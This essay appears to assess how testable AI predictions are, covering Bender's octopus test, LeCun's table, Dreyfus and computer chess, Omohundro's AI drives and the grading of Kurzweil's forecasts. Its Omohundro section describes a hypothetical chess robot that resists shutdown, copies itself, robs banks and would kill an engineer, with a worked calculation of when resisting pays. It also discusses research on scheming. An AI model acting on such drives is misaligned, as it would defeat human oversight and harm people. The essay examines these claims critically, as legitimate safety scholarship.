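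To make the octopus argument testable, researchers could train a model on text prediction alone. A panel would write 200 new practical problems, the model and a person in another city would each answer them by text, and volunteers would carry out the advice. If the model's advice worked as often as the person's, the model would pass the octopus test. The restriction to text matters because Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs. Today's leading models also learn from images and human feedback, so their successes do not directly test the original claim. Laboratories have little commercial reason to train their best models on text alone, so the test may never happen.

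Bender held to her position in the 2025 debate. According to the Computer History Museum, she argued that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that companies must not hide the data needed to check it. In her view, a test that puts text in and gets text out measures how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but he thought people could judge it by probing a system in conversation. They disagreed about what counts as evidence, and neither accepted benchmarks, so another high score would not settle the question.

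### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a much more specific example in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down. He concluded that a machine trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was, even an imaginary "GPT-5000".

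This is a far better prediction than anything in the Chinese room argument, because it specifies a fact and a class of machines, and "never" means that a single success refutes it. Chatbots built on text-only models were answering the question correctly within about a year.

LeCun argued that no text contains the information and that a model cannot work out what no text states. The correct answers show that at least one of these claims is wrong, but not which one. The model may have learned the answer from text, since novels and accident reports contain plenty of cups that slide or spill when somebody bumps a table, or it might have combined facts about weight and friction from different texts. The interview has also made the question harder to study, because models can now learn what happens to the object from its transcript. A careful tester would change the scene and ask about a book on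 a tray on a moving trolley, or about a plate when somebody whips the tablecloth out from under it.

LeCun's table example failed, but he kept the broader view it was meant to support. The Language Log post *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in a later talk that nobody will get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models. That could still be true, since the table was only one possible obstacle, but it is much harder to check. Developers now add images, human feedback and practice on problems with checkable answers. If one of their systems reached human level, LeCun's supporters could say that the developers had done more than scale up an LLM. To make the claim testable, he and his critics would have to agree now on which of those additions still count as "just scaling up".

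## Dreyfus on chess: a claim strengthened by critics and softened by its author

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that by 1967 a computer "will be the world's chess champion". He made an exception in case the rules kept computers out. Simon had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it the following January in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

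The forecast was testable as written because it gave a deadline and a kind of machine, and chess already had a procedure for deciding the champion. Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, which would have been much harder to judge. The weak point in the chess forecast was its exception for rules barring computers, because a ban would have kept the forecast from failing however badly they played. In the end the exception didn't matter. In November 1967 the best-known program was still losing most of its games against ordinary tournament players, so the forecast had failed.

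IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, more than 29 years after the deadline. The title was not at stake, so on a literal reading no computer has been world champion. Most people still accept 1997 as the date, since Simon was plainly talking about how well a computer would play.

### What Dreyfus wrote in 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecast two years before it was due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists whose early successes had convinced them that they would soon make gold. In a chapter on the current state of the field, he reviewed the chess programs of the day. One, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus concluded, "Still no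 chess program can play even amateur chess".

That sentence describes the programs of 1965. It was roughly fair, though four pages earlier Dreyfus had quoted a description of a 1957 program as having played two "passable amateur games". Amateurs range from beginners to players just short of master strength, so whether the sentence was true depends on which amateurs he meant.

Dreyfus argued that a good player first "zeroes in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, without checking the pieces one at a time, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. A computer, he thought, could only count out, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Programmers hoped to shorten the search with rules of thumb, but Dreyfus expected these to be circular. For example, to tell whether a piece is in danger, a program may have to work out whether checkmate is threatened,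 which may in turn depend on which pieces are in danger.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activities into four areas. He put chess in the area of formal systems too complex to calculate completely, where he thought programming could succeed "to only a small extent". He was blunter in his summary, writing that significant developments in this area must await "computers of an entirely different sort" and that the human brain is the only existing example.

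Dreyfus was less consistent about how firm this limit was. He granted that his objection was only practical for chess, because a machine could in principle calculate every line of play. He wrote that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and cleverer programs would bring, but that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that it "is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

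A fair testable version of Dreyfus's claim might be: "Digital computers will get only a little better at chess than they are now, and playing well will take a different kind of machine." It has no deadline, and Dreyfus never said how much improvement would be more than a little.

### The child and the game against MacHack

Many people remember a much stronger claim. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history on an anthropology blog, says that Dreyfus believed a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". The 1965 paper does not say this, and it gives a counterexample, a Los Alamos program that had already beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. The child probably comes from Dreyfus's report that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program, which is easy to misremember as a claim that no program could beat a child.

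The stronger claim also made a better story, because Dreyfus later lost to a computer himself. In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. According to Chess.com's *MacHack Attack*, the program got into trouble, escaped by checking repeatedly until it could force an exchange of queens, and later checkmated Dreyfus in the middle of the board. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with no comment except his line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about 1965 and had made no prediction.

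Beating Dreyfus proved little about how good MacHack was. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. The program's tournament results are better evidence. In January 1967 it lost four games and drew one. That spring it beat a player rated 1510, the first win by a program over a person in a rated event. ChessBase, a chess software company, puts MacHack at the level of a local club player and quotes Greenblatt's figures of 1523 for its official rating and 1820 for its best tournament performance. On the American scale, 1820 falls in class A, the class just below expert.

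So a computer was playing amateur chess about sixteen months after Dreyfus wrote that none could. This made his report out of date but did not show it had been wrong in 1965.

### Papert's reply

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, argued more carefully than the newsletter had. He separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. He also noted that "no program can" is ambiguous, since it may mean that no existing program can do something or that no program ever could.

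Papert doubted that the line about amateur chess was merely a report. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear. The question was fair, because Dreyfus offered the weakness of programs in 1965 as evidence that a limit was near. But that evidence is distinct from the prediction itself. If the evidence goes out of date, the prediction loses some support but may still come true.

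Papert's best argument was to ask whether MacHack counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because the program was nowhere near world champion level, then his boundary might lie beyond the ability of most human players, and he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary people. If he said yes, his way of locating the boundary had failed almost at once. Dreyfus faced this dilemma because he had never defined "significant" and "near", and Papert was in effect asking him for resolution criteria.

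Papert also attacked Dreyfus's contrast between chess and checkers, which computers already played well. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert thought this absurd. He took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position, which gives 7<sup>20</sup>, or about 80 million billion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer examining a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years. Checkers programs therefore had to stop far short of twenty moves, as chess programs did.

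Chess is harder still. With about thirty legal moves in a position, looking six moves ahead produces 729 million sequences, compared with about 118,000 in checkers. But this is a difference of quantity, which a faster machine can overcome. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Their disagreement about chess therefore depended on whether speed could make up for the lack of zeroing in. Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, settled the matter in Papert's favour.

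Dreyfus and Papert also changed the strength of Simon's claims, as others were doing with Dreyfus's. Dreyfus accused Simon of implying, in a 1962 article, that the chess forecast was almost fulfilled. Papert pointed out that the article described a set of rules that people could follow to find winning combinations, and did not announce a computer program. But Papert had himself defended Simon's forecast at a 1966 symposium as a reasonable statement of "a possible goal for the near future", although Simon had said "will be". Each side widened its opponent's claim and narrowed its own, as Schopenhauer jokingly recommended.

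### Dreyfus's later account

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) complained that Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* had misrepresented him as saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In an endnote he printed the original passage and called it, accurately, "simply a correct report of the state of the art".

Armstrong and colleagues discuss a broader defence from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, that Dreyfus had never claimed AI achievements were impossible. They see "no reason to pay attention to later re-interpretations", because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress was bounded. As evidence, they quote his remark about a near boundary and his advice to think, in the long run, of "non-digital automata".

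The remark about the boundary supports Armstrong and colleagues better than the advice does. Dreyfus's advice was about machines for "informal information", meaning everyday situations without fixed rules, but they leave out the opening clause that says so. Chess has fixed rules, so the advice doesn't apply to it. They could have made their point with his summary, which does cover the area that includes chess.

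Dreyfus's 1972 book also counts against the broader defence, because in it he still claimed a limit for computer chess while correcting Toffler. By then MacHack had stopped improving and was losing its tournament games, and Dreyfus wrote that this was to be expected "given the limitations of digital computers".

### The three versions against the record

| Version | Support in the 1965 paper | Result |
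|---|---|---|
| As critics put it: no computer will ever beat a human at chess, even a child | None, and the Los Alamos example contradicts it | False by 1967 |
| As the paper supports it: digital computers will improve only a little, and playing well needs another kind of machine | Good, though Dreyfus varied in how sure he was | Doubtful from 1967, false by 1997 |
| As Dreyfus later put it: he described the programs of 1965 and called nothing impossible | Good for the line about amateur chess, poor for the paper as a whole | Roughly true of 1965, but rules out nothing later |

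The middle version has no exact date of failure because "a little" has no exact meaning. The best guide in the paper is Dreyfus's phrase "even amateur chess", which suggests that he would have regarded amateur play as real progress. By that standard, the prediction was doubtful in 1967. A defender could reply that a club player is still far below a master, which would have sounded convincing in 1972, when MacHack had stopped improving. After Deep Blue, the prediction was wrong under any plausible definition of "a little".

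Dreyfus's account of human play has held up better than his forecast. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its trained network picked out the moves worth examining, which could fairly be called zeroing in. But AlphaZero ran on digital chips, the kind of machine Dreyfus thought would be inadequate.

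Armstrong and colleagues also credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting that "decent" chess computers were a long way off. That is true if "decent" means master strength and false if it means a good club player. Sceptics also get some credit too easily. Under *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of the same analysis, one reader objected that somebody who says no to everything will often be right, so a single success shows little skill. Stuart Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given good reasons, such as that people and programs played differently. Those reasons deserve credit as an explanation, separately from the score on the forecast.

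### When a later clarification counts

Armstrong and colleagues judge a prediction by its wording at the time. That rule works well in this dispute. It excludes the story about the child, holds Simon to "will be", and prevents Dreyfus from recasting a whole paper about limits as a survey of old programs. It does not settle whether to grade "may be near" or "is near", since Dreyfus wrote both in 1965. The grader should report both and say which one the verdict is based on.

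The rule is too strict if it means ignoring everything an author says later. Dreyfus's endnote about Toffler was a late clarification, and it was correct. A reader can check it by seeing whether the original text supports the same reading without the note. The original does support it, because the disputed sentence comes in a chapter on the state of the field and follows a list of existing programs. The claim that he never called anything impossible has weaker support. His concession that the objection to chess was only practical supports it, but his summary goes against it.

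A clarification also deserves more weight if it is made before anybody knows the result, especially if it makes the claim easier to refute. If Dreyfus had written in 1966 that by "amateur" he meant a club player, and that he expected no program of that strength before 1980, critics could have held him to it. Instead, he protested after he had lost to MacHack, and his protest made his position harder to refute. An author may change his mind, but his new view is a new prediction, and the old one should still be judged as he made it.

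Readers have a bias of their own, called hindsight bias. Once they know an outcome, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and they rated it as more likely than did people who had not been told the outcome. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened.

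A reader in 1972 could have found Dreyfus prophetic, but someone who reads the same pages after 1997 may find his confidence foolish and miss how often he qualified it. Faulty memory makes such misreadings worse. In the discussion of the blog version, another reader recalled a Dreyfus book as basically saying that chess was fundamentally too difficult for a computer, and had drawn lessons about the human brain from the failure of that claim.

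Armstrong and colleagues advise readers to put aside everything that happened later, but Fischhoff's experiment suggests that trying to do so is not enough. It is safer to have one person who doesn't know the outcome write down what the text predicts and what would count against it, and have another compare this with the record. It is now hard to find someone who doesn't know how computer chess turned out, so the first step is best done while the outcome is still unknown.

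## Omohundro's AI drives: the difference between "could" and "would"

*The Basic AI Drives*, a well-known argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) that AI could be dangerous, can be read as a cautious claim or a bold one, like Dreyfus's paper. It argues that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. The robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program this behaviour, because all of it would help the robot win at chess.

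### How a chess robot becomes dangerous

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or logical rules. He went through the steps of his argument in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so improving its own program is one of the most useful things it can do. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would do lasting damage, so it would also work out exactly what its goal is and guard it. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it would protect itself. Almost every goal is also easier to achieve with more energy, matter, space and time.

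Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, took the example further. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot would have a reason to rob banks. If an engineer kept trying to unplug it, the robot would have a reason to kill him, since its goal doesn't penalize murder. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. Other writers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with different final goals tend to need the same means.

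As an invented example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owners switch it off. If resisting has a 1 percent chance of success, it brings an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 wins, so a robot that cares only about winning resists. If its designers add a penalty for resisting, worth 50 wins, resisting scores 10 − 50 = −40, and the robot lets its owners switch it off. But if its chance of success rises to 10 percent, resisting scores 100 − 50 = 50, and the robot resists again. Its behaviour depends on everything it values and on its chance of success, and we can't infer either just from knowing that it plays chess.

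### Two predictions in one argument

Armstrong and colleagues divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. With their quantifiers written out, the two forms are:

- **Weak form:** for almost any goal, at least one possible system built to pursue it would develop the drives without anyone programming them in.
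- **Strong form:** for almost any goal, almost every sufficiently powerful system built to pursue it will very probably develop the drives, unless its designers counteract them.

Armstrong and colleagues consider the weak form nearly certain, because each step makes the AI better at what its designers built it to do. They think the strong form needs further assumptions.

In the abstract on his website, Omohundro (2007) made the strong claim that the drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The qualifiers "sufficiently advanced" and "unless explicitly counteracted" make this claim hard to test. If a powerful system shows no drives, a defender can say that it was not advanced enough or that its designers must have counteracted them. Until somebody defines these terms, the strong claim rules out almost nothing.

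Both forms are also easy to confuse with a claim about what would be useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates "Goal Realization", the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals, from "Goal Pursuit", the claim that agents will seek power. Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. For example, a fortune would help most pianists give more concerts, but few would rob a bank to get one. Anyone predicting a catastrophe must also show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

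Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. A warehouse full of computers is worth more than a gold mine to a chess robot, but perhaps not to a robot that makes jewellery. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

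### Making the strong form testable

A testable version must specify which systems it covers, what they will do, under what conditions and how often. The replacements here are only one way to do this for the drive towards self-protection.

| What to specify | Omohundro's wording | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "sufficiently advanced", "of any design" | The ten AI agents that score highest on a named index on 1 January 2028 |
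| Behaviour | Self-protection | Any action, beyond objecting in words, that delays a shutdown |
| Conditions | "unless explicitly counteracted" | Ordinary tasks drawn at random, no instructions about shutdown, and no earlier training to accept it |
| Frequency | "will" | At least half of 200 trials, for at least eight of the ten agents |

The result states how often the behaviour occurs in a given setting, according to a given evaluator, which is the form that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* for claims about behaviour. The rate can depend heavily on the evaluator. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the proportion counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

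The conditions are the hardest part to get right. Companies train the models they sell to follow instructions. If that counts as counteracting the drives, testers can't use commercial models and will need versions from before this training, which companies rarely release. If it doesn't count, an obedient model is evidence against the strong form. The test is also relevant to the dispute only if Omohundro's defenders agree beforehand that the ten agents are "sufficiently advanced".

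### What the strong form assumes

If, as some philosophers argue, an AI could have any motive a human can have, then the strong form suggests that humans should show the drives too. Armstrong and colleagues point out that many don't. Some people turn down high-powered careers, and some distrust cleverness, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Defending the strong form therefore requires assuming either that AIs would have different motives from many humans, or that these humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but see no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

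A commenter on *AI prediction case study 5*, a blog version of the analysis, objected that people who give up some rationality for pleasure are not counterexamples. Rationality is a means to an end, and someone who spends money on a trip to Tahiti hasn't shown that they never wanted money. The objection is sound, but the drive it describes is milder than Omohundro's. The traveller wants money but eventually stops earning it to enjoy the beach, whereas Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it never stops. Another comment gives a better reason to expect AIs to differ from us. Humans have short working lives and learning takes them a lot of effort, so self-improvement may not benefit them as it would a machine.

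The strong form also assumes that AIs will turn themselves into strict maximisers of expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as in the calculations about resisting shutdown. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

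The reason an agent should want to be consistent comes from a separate argument. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals can also exploit such preferences for profit. Omohundro and Armstrong and colleagues do not separate this argument from the theorem, but the theorem itself does not cover exploitation.

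Neither the theorem nor the argument shows that an inconsistent AI would choose to become a strict maximiser. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so any real system can only approximate it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a maximiser would sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in utility, so an AI that understood itself poorly might see the change as a danger to things it valued. People fall for extended warranties but rarely let anyone cheat them repeatedly, and an equally careful AI would gain little from perfect consistency. A group of AIs might even agree to stay less than fully rational to get along.

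Omohundro had already argued in his 2008 talk that a self-improving AI would look for weaknesses in itself that nobody had yet exploited, and remove them if that did not take too many resources. So the strong form depends on whether remaining exploitable would be worse for the AI than becoming a strict maximiser. It is most likely to be worse where ruthless competitors are looking for the AI's mistakes.

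Calling an AI an expected utility maximiser also rules out less than it seems to. Any sequence of choices maximises some utility function, if the function can be strange enough. A robot that lets people unplug it could be maximising the number of times it obeys. To conclude from utility maximisation that an AI would rob a bank, Omohundro needs to assume that realistic goals are simple, like winning at chess, and that AIs will sacrifice everything else to them.

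In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it fairly reasonable to assume that an AI would have simple goals, because most proposed AI goals were simple and human morality is hard to write into a program. The assumption is less safe now that developers train language models to balance many aims, such as helping users and refusing harmful requests. It could still be true, since nobody can reliably tell what goals this training produces.

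Armstrong and colleagues also suggest treating the drives as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers could then explain how their system differs from the model and whether the difference makes it safer. This is a good use of Omohundro's argument even if the strong form is false, but it no longer predicts what most AIs will do.

### How debaters switch between the forms

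A debater can defend a modest claim but draw conclusions from a bolder one. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a machine which wants to play good chess, and can't play while it is off, "should" try to stay on. Here "should" means that staying on would serve the machine's goal, which few people would deny. But in 2013 Omohundro had concluded that the chess robot "will become a killer", which is a prediction about what the robot will do. The one-sentence version doesn't answer someone who doubts that prediction, because it supports only the modest claim.

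Armstrong and colleagues also blur the difference between "could" and "would". They argue that Omohundro's thesis gains support because critics keep proposing easy ways to remove the danger and its defenders keep finding flaws in them. A flaw in a safeguard shows that harm could still occur, which supports the weak form of the thesis, but it doesn't show how often harm would occur.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of refuting the strong form and dismissing the weak one too. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, presents Omohundro as arguing that for AIs of the kind we already have, goals "will always justify the means". This leaves out his exception for systems whose designers counteract the drives. He was partly to blame for the mention of existing AIs, since he had told his 2008 audience that the argument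 applied to all the systems discussed at the conference, once they were powerful enough. Still, the example of harmless chess programs refutes only the claim about present systems. It doesn't show that the whole argument is a fantasy, because a more capable program could develop the drives.

Other critics accept the weak form but dismiss its importance. On the economics site Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan answered Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that AIs would not automatically be nice. Caplan rewrote the premise as "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice" and found it plausible, but no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. He accepted it only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose, so he did not address unintended harm. The weak form deserves a separate answer, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can be worth worrying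 about.

### Lessons from the ape-language studies

By 2026, researchers testing language models had seen behavior that resembles some of the drives, which supports the weak form. It is less clear how such results bear on the strong form. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

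A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". This could have been a new phrase for a new thing or a coincidence, and her trainers had not worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, later documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange. The apes may have been signing almost at random until they got what they wanted.

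Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the research on scheming. Some researchers use the word for harmful behaviour that a model was told to produce, while others use it only for behaviour that nobody asked for, so one researcher can treat a result as proof and another can dismiss it as irrelevant. Anecdotes are a poor guide to how often something happens. If a tennis player calls one good serve out, a spectator can't tell whether she is a cheat or made a mistake.

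Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to attempt. One well-documented case can show a capability, but the strong form is about propensity, so it needs rates and a comparison. For example, a model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down might waver just as much between conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend, and only a comparison would reveal this. Summerfield and colleagues think many of the existing methods cannot support strong claims for or against scheming, and they do not conclude that it is unlikely.

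Defenders of this research can reply that a single case is sometimes enough. One lie refutes the claim "this model never deceives its users", and a tester looking for faults before a release may need nothing more. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but they want to know whether the behaviour can be repeated. They also concede that, unlike the apes in their analogy, AI models improve every few months, so a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful.

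Another reply is that waiting for proof of the strong form would be reckless if the drives could lead to catastrophe. Gupta and colleagues take this objection seriously and note that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after their harms were apparent. They answer that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they don't describe it as settled. A regulator could therefore require companies to test the off switches on their AI systems because the drives could arise, without claiming that they will.

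## Grading lists of forecasts: Kurzweil's for 2009 and Cotra's for 2026

One correct forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable. A list is better evidence, but whoever grades it has to decide where one forecast ends and the next begins, how to treat forecasts too vague to grade, and whose interpretation to use. These decisions can double a score. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009. He later put his own accuracy at 94 percent and then at 86 percent, while nine volunteers put it at about 43 percent.

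### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong broke Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on Reddit to grade them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different, randomly assigned order for as long as they liked, marking them true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. The random order kept them from choosing the statements they found easiest.

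Armstrong published his instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He counted anything that came true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had given many forecasts a ten-year deadline just because ten is a round number. He told the volunteers to ask whether a person who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. "Two mighty towers will fall" would fail this test because nobody could have known beforehand what it meant, even though it seems to fit the attacks of September 2001. An obvious forecast, such as that computers would get faster, counted as much as a bold one. Each of the nine volunteers had to decide for themselves what "many" or "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, so some of their disagreements were about what the forecasts meant rather than what had happened by 2009.

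They made 531 assessments, about three for each statement: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 that they could not classify. Armstrong and colleagues report a success rate of 42 percent, which they got by adding the rounded percentages for true and weakly true, 27 and 15. The counts give 43 percent. Other ways of counting change the result much more.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Calculation | Score |
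|---|---|---|---|
| True | All assessments | 146 / 531 | 27% |
| True or weakly true | All assessments | 228 / 531 | 43% |
| True | Only "true" and "false" | 146 / 318 | 46% |
| True or weakly true | All except unclassifiable | 228 / 473 | 48% |
| True, weakly true or unclassifiable | All assessments | 286 / 531 | 54% |

Leaving out the unclassifiable answers raises Kurzweil's score by five points. Excluding them is defensible if the statements were never really forecasts, but it also rewards forecasters for wording their doubtful claims vaguely, because those claims don't lower their score when they fail. It is safer to report the share of unclassifiable answers, here 11 percent, next to the score.

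The blogger Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, correctly objects that adding up votes is not the same as counting true statements. The 43 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen assessment was favourable, not the share of statements that came true. The volunteers followed their random lists with only three slips in 531 assessments, so Luu is mistaken when he complains that they picked statements arbitrarily. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but when Armstrong averaged the nine volunteers' scores instead, the results changed by only about one point.

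A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia graded more harshly. They rated only 30 percent of the statements at least weakly true and 57 percent at least weakly false, according to Armstrong's post on the results, also called *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Armstrong and colleagues trust these figures less because the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade and could see each other's answers. Armstrong had also left out his instruction to judge each statement separately, so some volunteers may have marked a true statement false because it stood next to a false one.

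### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil first announced a score in January 2010, after a blogger listed seven of his forecasts that seemed wrong. According to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 forecasts for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 102 in total. He had a fair point about the seven, since a critic who picks out only the failures can make any forecaster look bad.

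In October, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the chapter in detail in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and this time found 147 forecasts. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a total of 127 out of 147.

By "essentially correct" he meant that a forecast would probably come true within a year or two. For example, he had expected a top supercomputer in 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. Kurzweil argued that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so being a few years late still supported his view over theirs. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make a statement about 2009 true. Lateness also explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. He would still score 78 percent if the 12 late forecasts were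 not counted as correct, and the volunteers had already allowed him two extra years.

Most of the gap seems to come from different readings of ordinary words. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also marked correct his forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because he counted cameras and music players as computers. He had forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on the desk and said that a chip with several cores contains several computers.

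Kurzweil also read his words narrowly when that helped. When critics said that glasses that project images into the eye had not caught on, he answered that he had never predicted they would be common. But he had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were. Rennie cites a projection from a 2008 market survey that such chips would make up only about 6 percent of the non-memory semiconductor market even in 2015.

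The volunteers could make mistakes too, because they often relied on what they happened to know. One reader who graded some of the forecasts admitted that he had nearly marked one false only because he had never heard of the products it described. Kurzweil did look for evidence, but mostly for evidence that supported his forecasts.

Another reader suggested checking the graders by giving half of them Kurzweil's statements and the other half the same statements reversed, so that "X will be common" becomes "X will not be common". If 60 percent accept the original and 60 percent accept the reverse, the total is 120 percent, and the graders are giving the forecaster the benefit of the doubt whichever claim he makes.

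### What counts as one forecast

In an earlier, smaller test, described in *Kurzweil's predictions*, Armstrong had divided the chapter into 63 paragraphs. So two people, each counting twice, had found 63, 108, 147 and 172 forecasts in it.

In this first test Armstrong drew ten paragraphs at random. He judged five at least weakly true, four at least weakly false and one impossible to classify. A reader graded the same ten and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent. He explained that he had failed a paragraph if any part was wrong, while Armstrong had passed it if most of it was right. The reader expected Kurzweil to do better if somebody graded the sentences one by one.

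By a rough calculation, the same record could score 43 percent when graded by statement and 10 percent when graded by paragraph. Armstrong's 172 statements average about 2.7 per paragraph. If each had a 43 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that a typical paragraph was entirely right would be 0.43<sup>2.7</sup>, or about 10 percent. The true figure would be higher, because statements in the same paragraph tend to be right or wrong together.

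Kurzweil's forecast about roads shows how splitting a forecast can change its score. He wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". As a single forecast this is false, because there were no intelligent roads. Armstrong split it into two statements, and one of the volunteers reported marking the one about intelligent roads false and the one about conventional roads true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50 percent on roads, even though the technology he predicted had not arrived. Some readers defended the split because he had asserted both things and either could have been wrong. The volunteer was uneasy about giving credit for something so trivial, but could not rule out that it only looked trivial in hindsight.

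One remedy is to grade difficulty as well as accuracy. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) does this for a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The grader scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplied the two scores. A difficulty of 1 meant that people already knew the claim, and 5 meant that there was no trend to base it on. This method would give Kurzweil little credit for his prediction about local roads. But a grader who knows what happened is in a poor position to judge how hard it was to predict.

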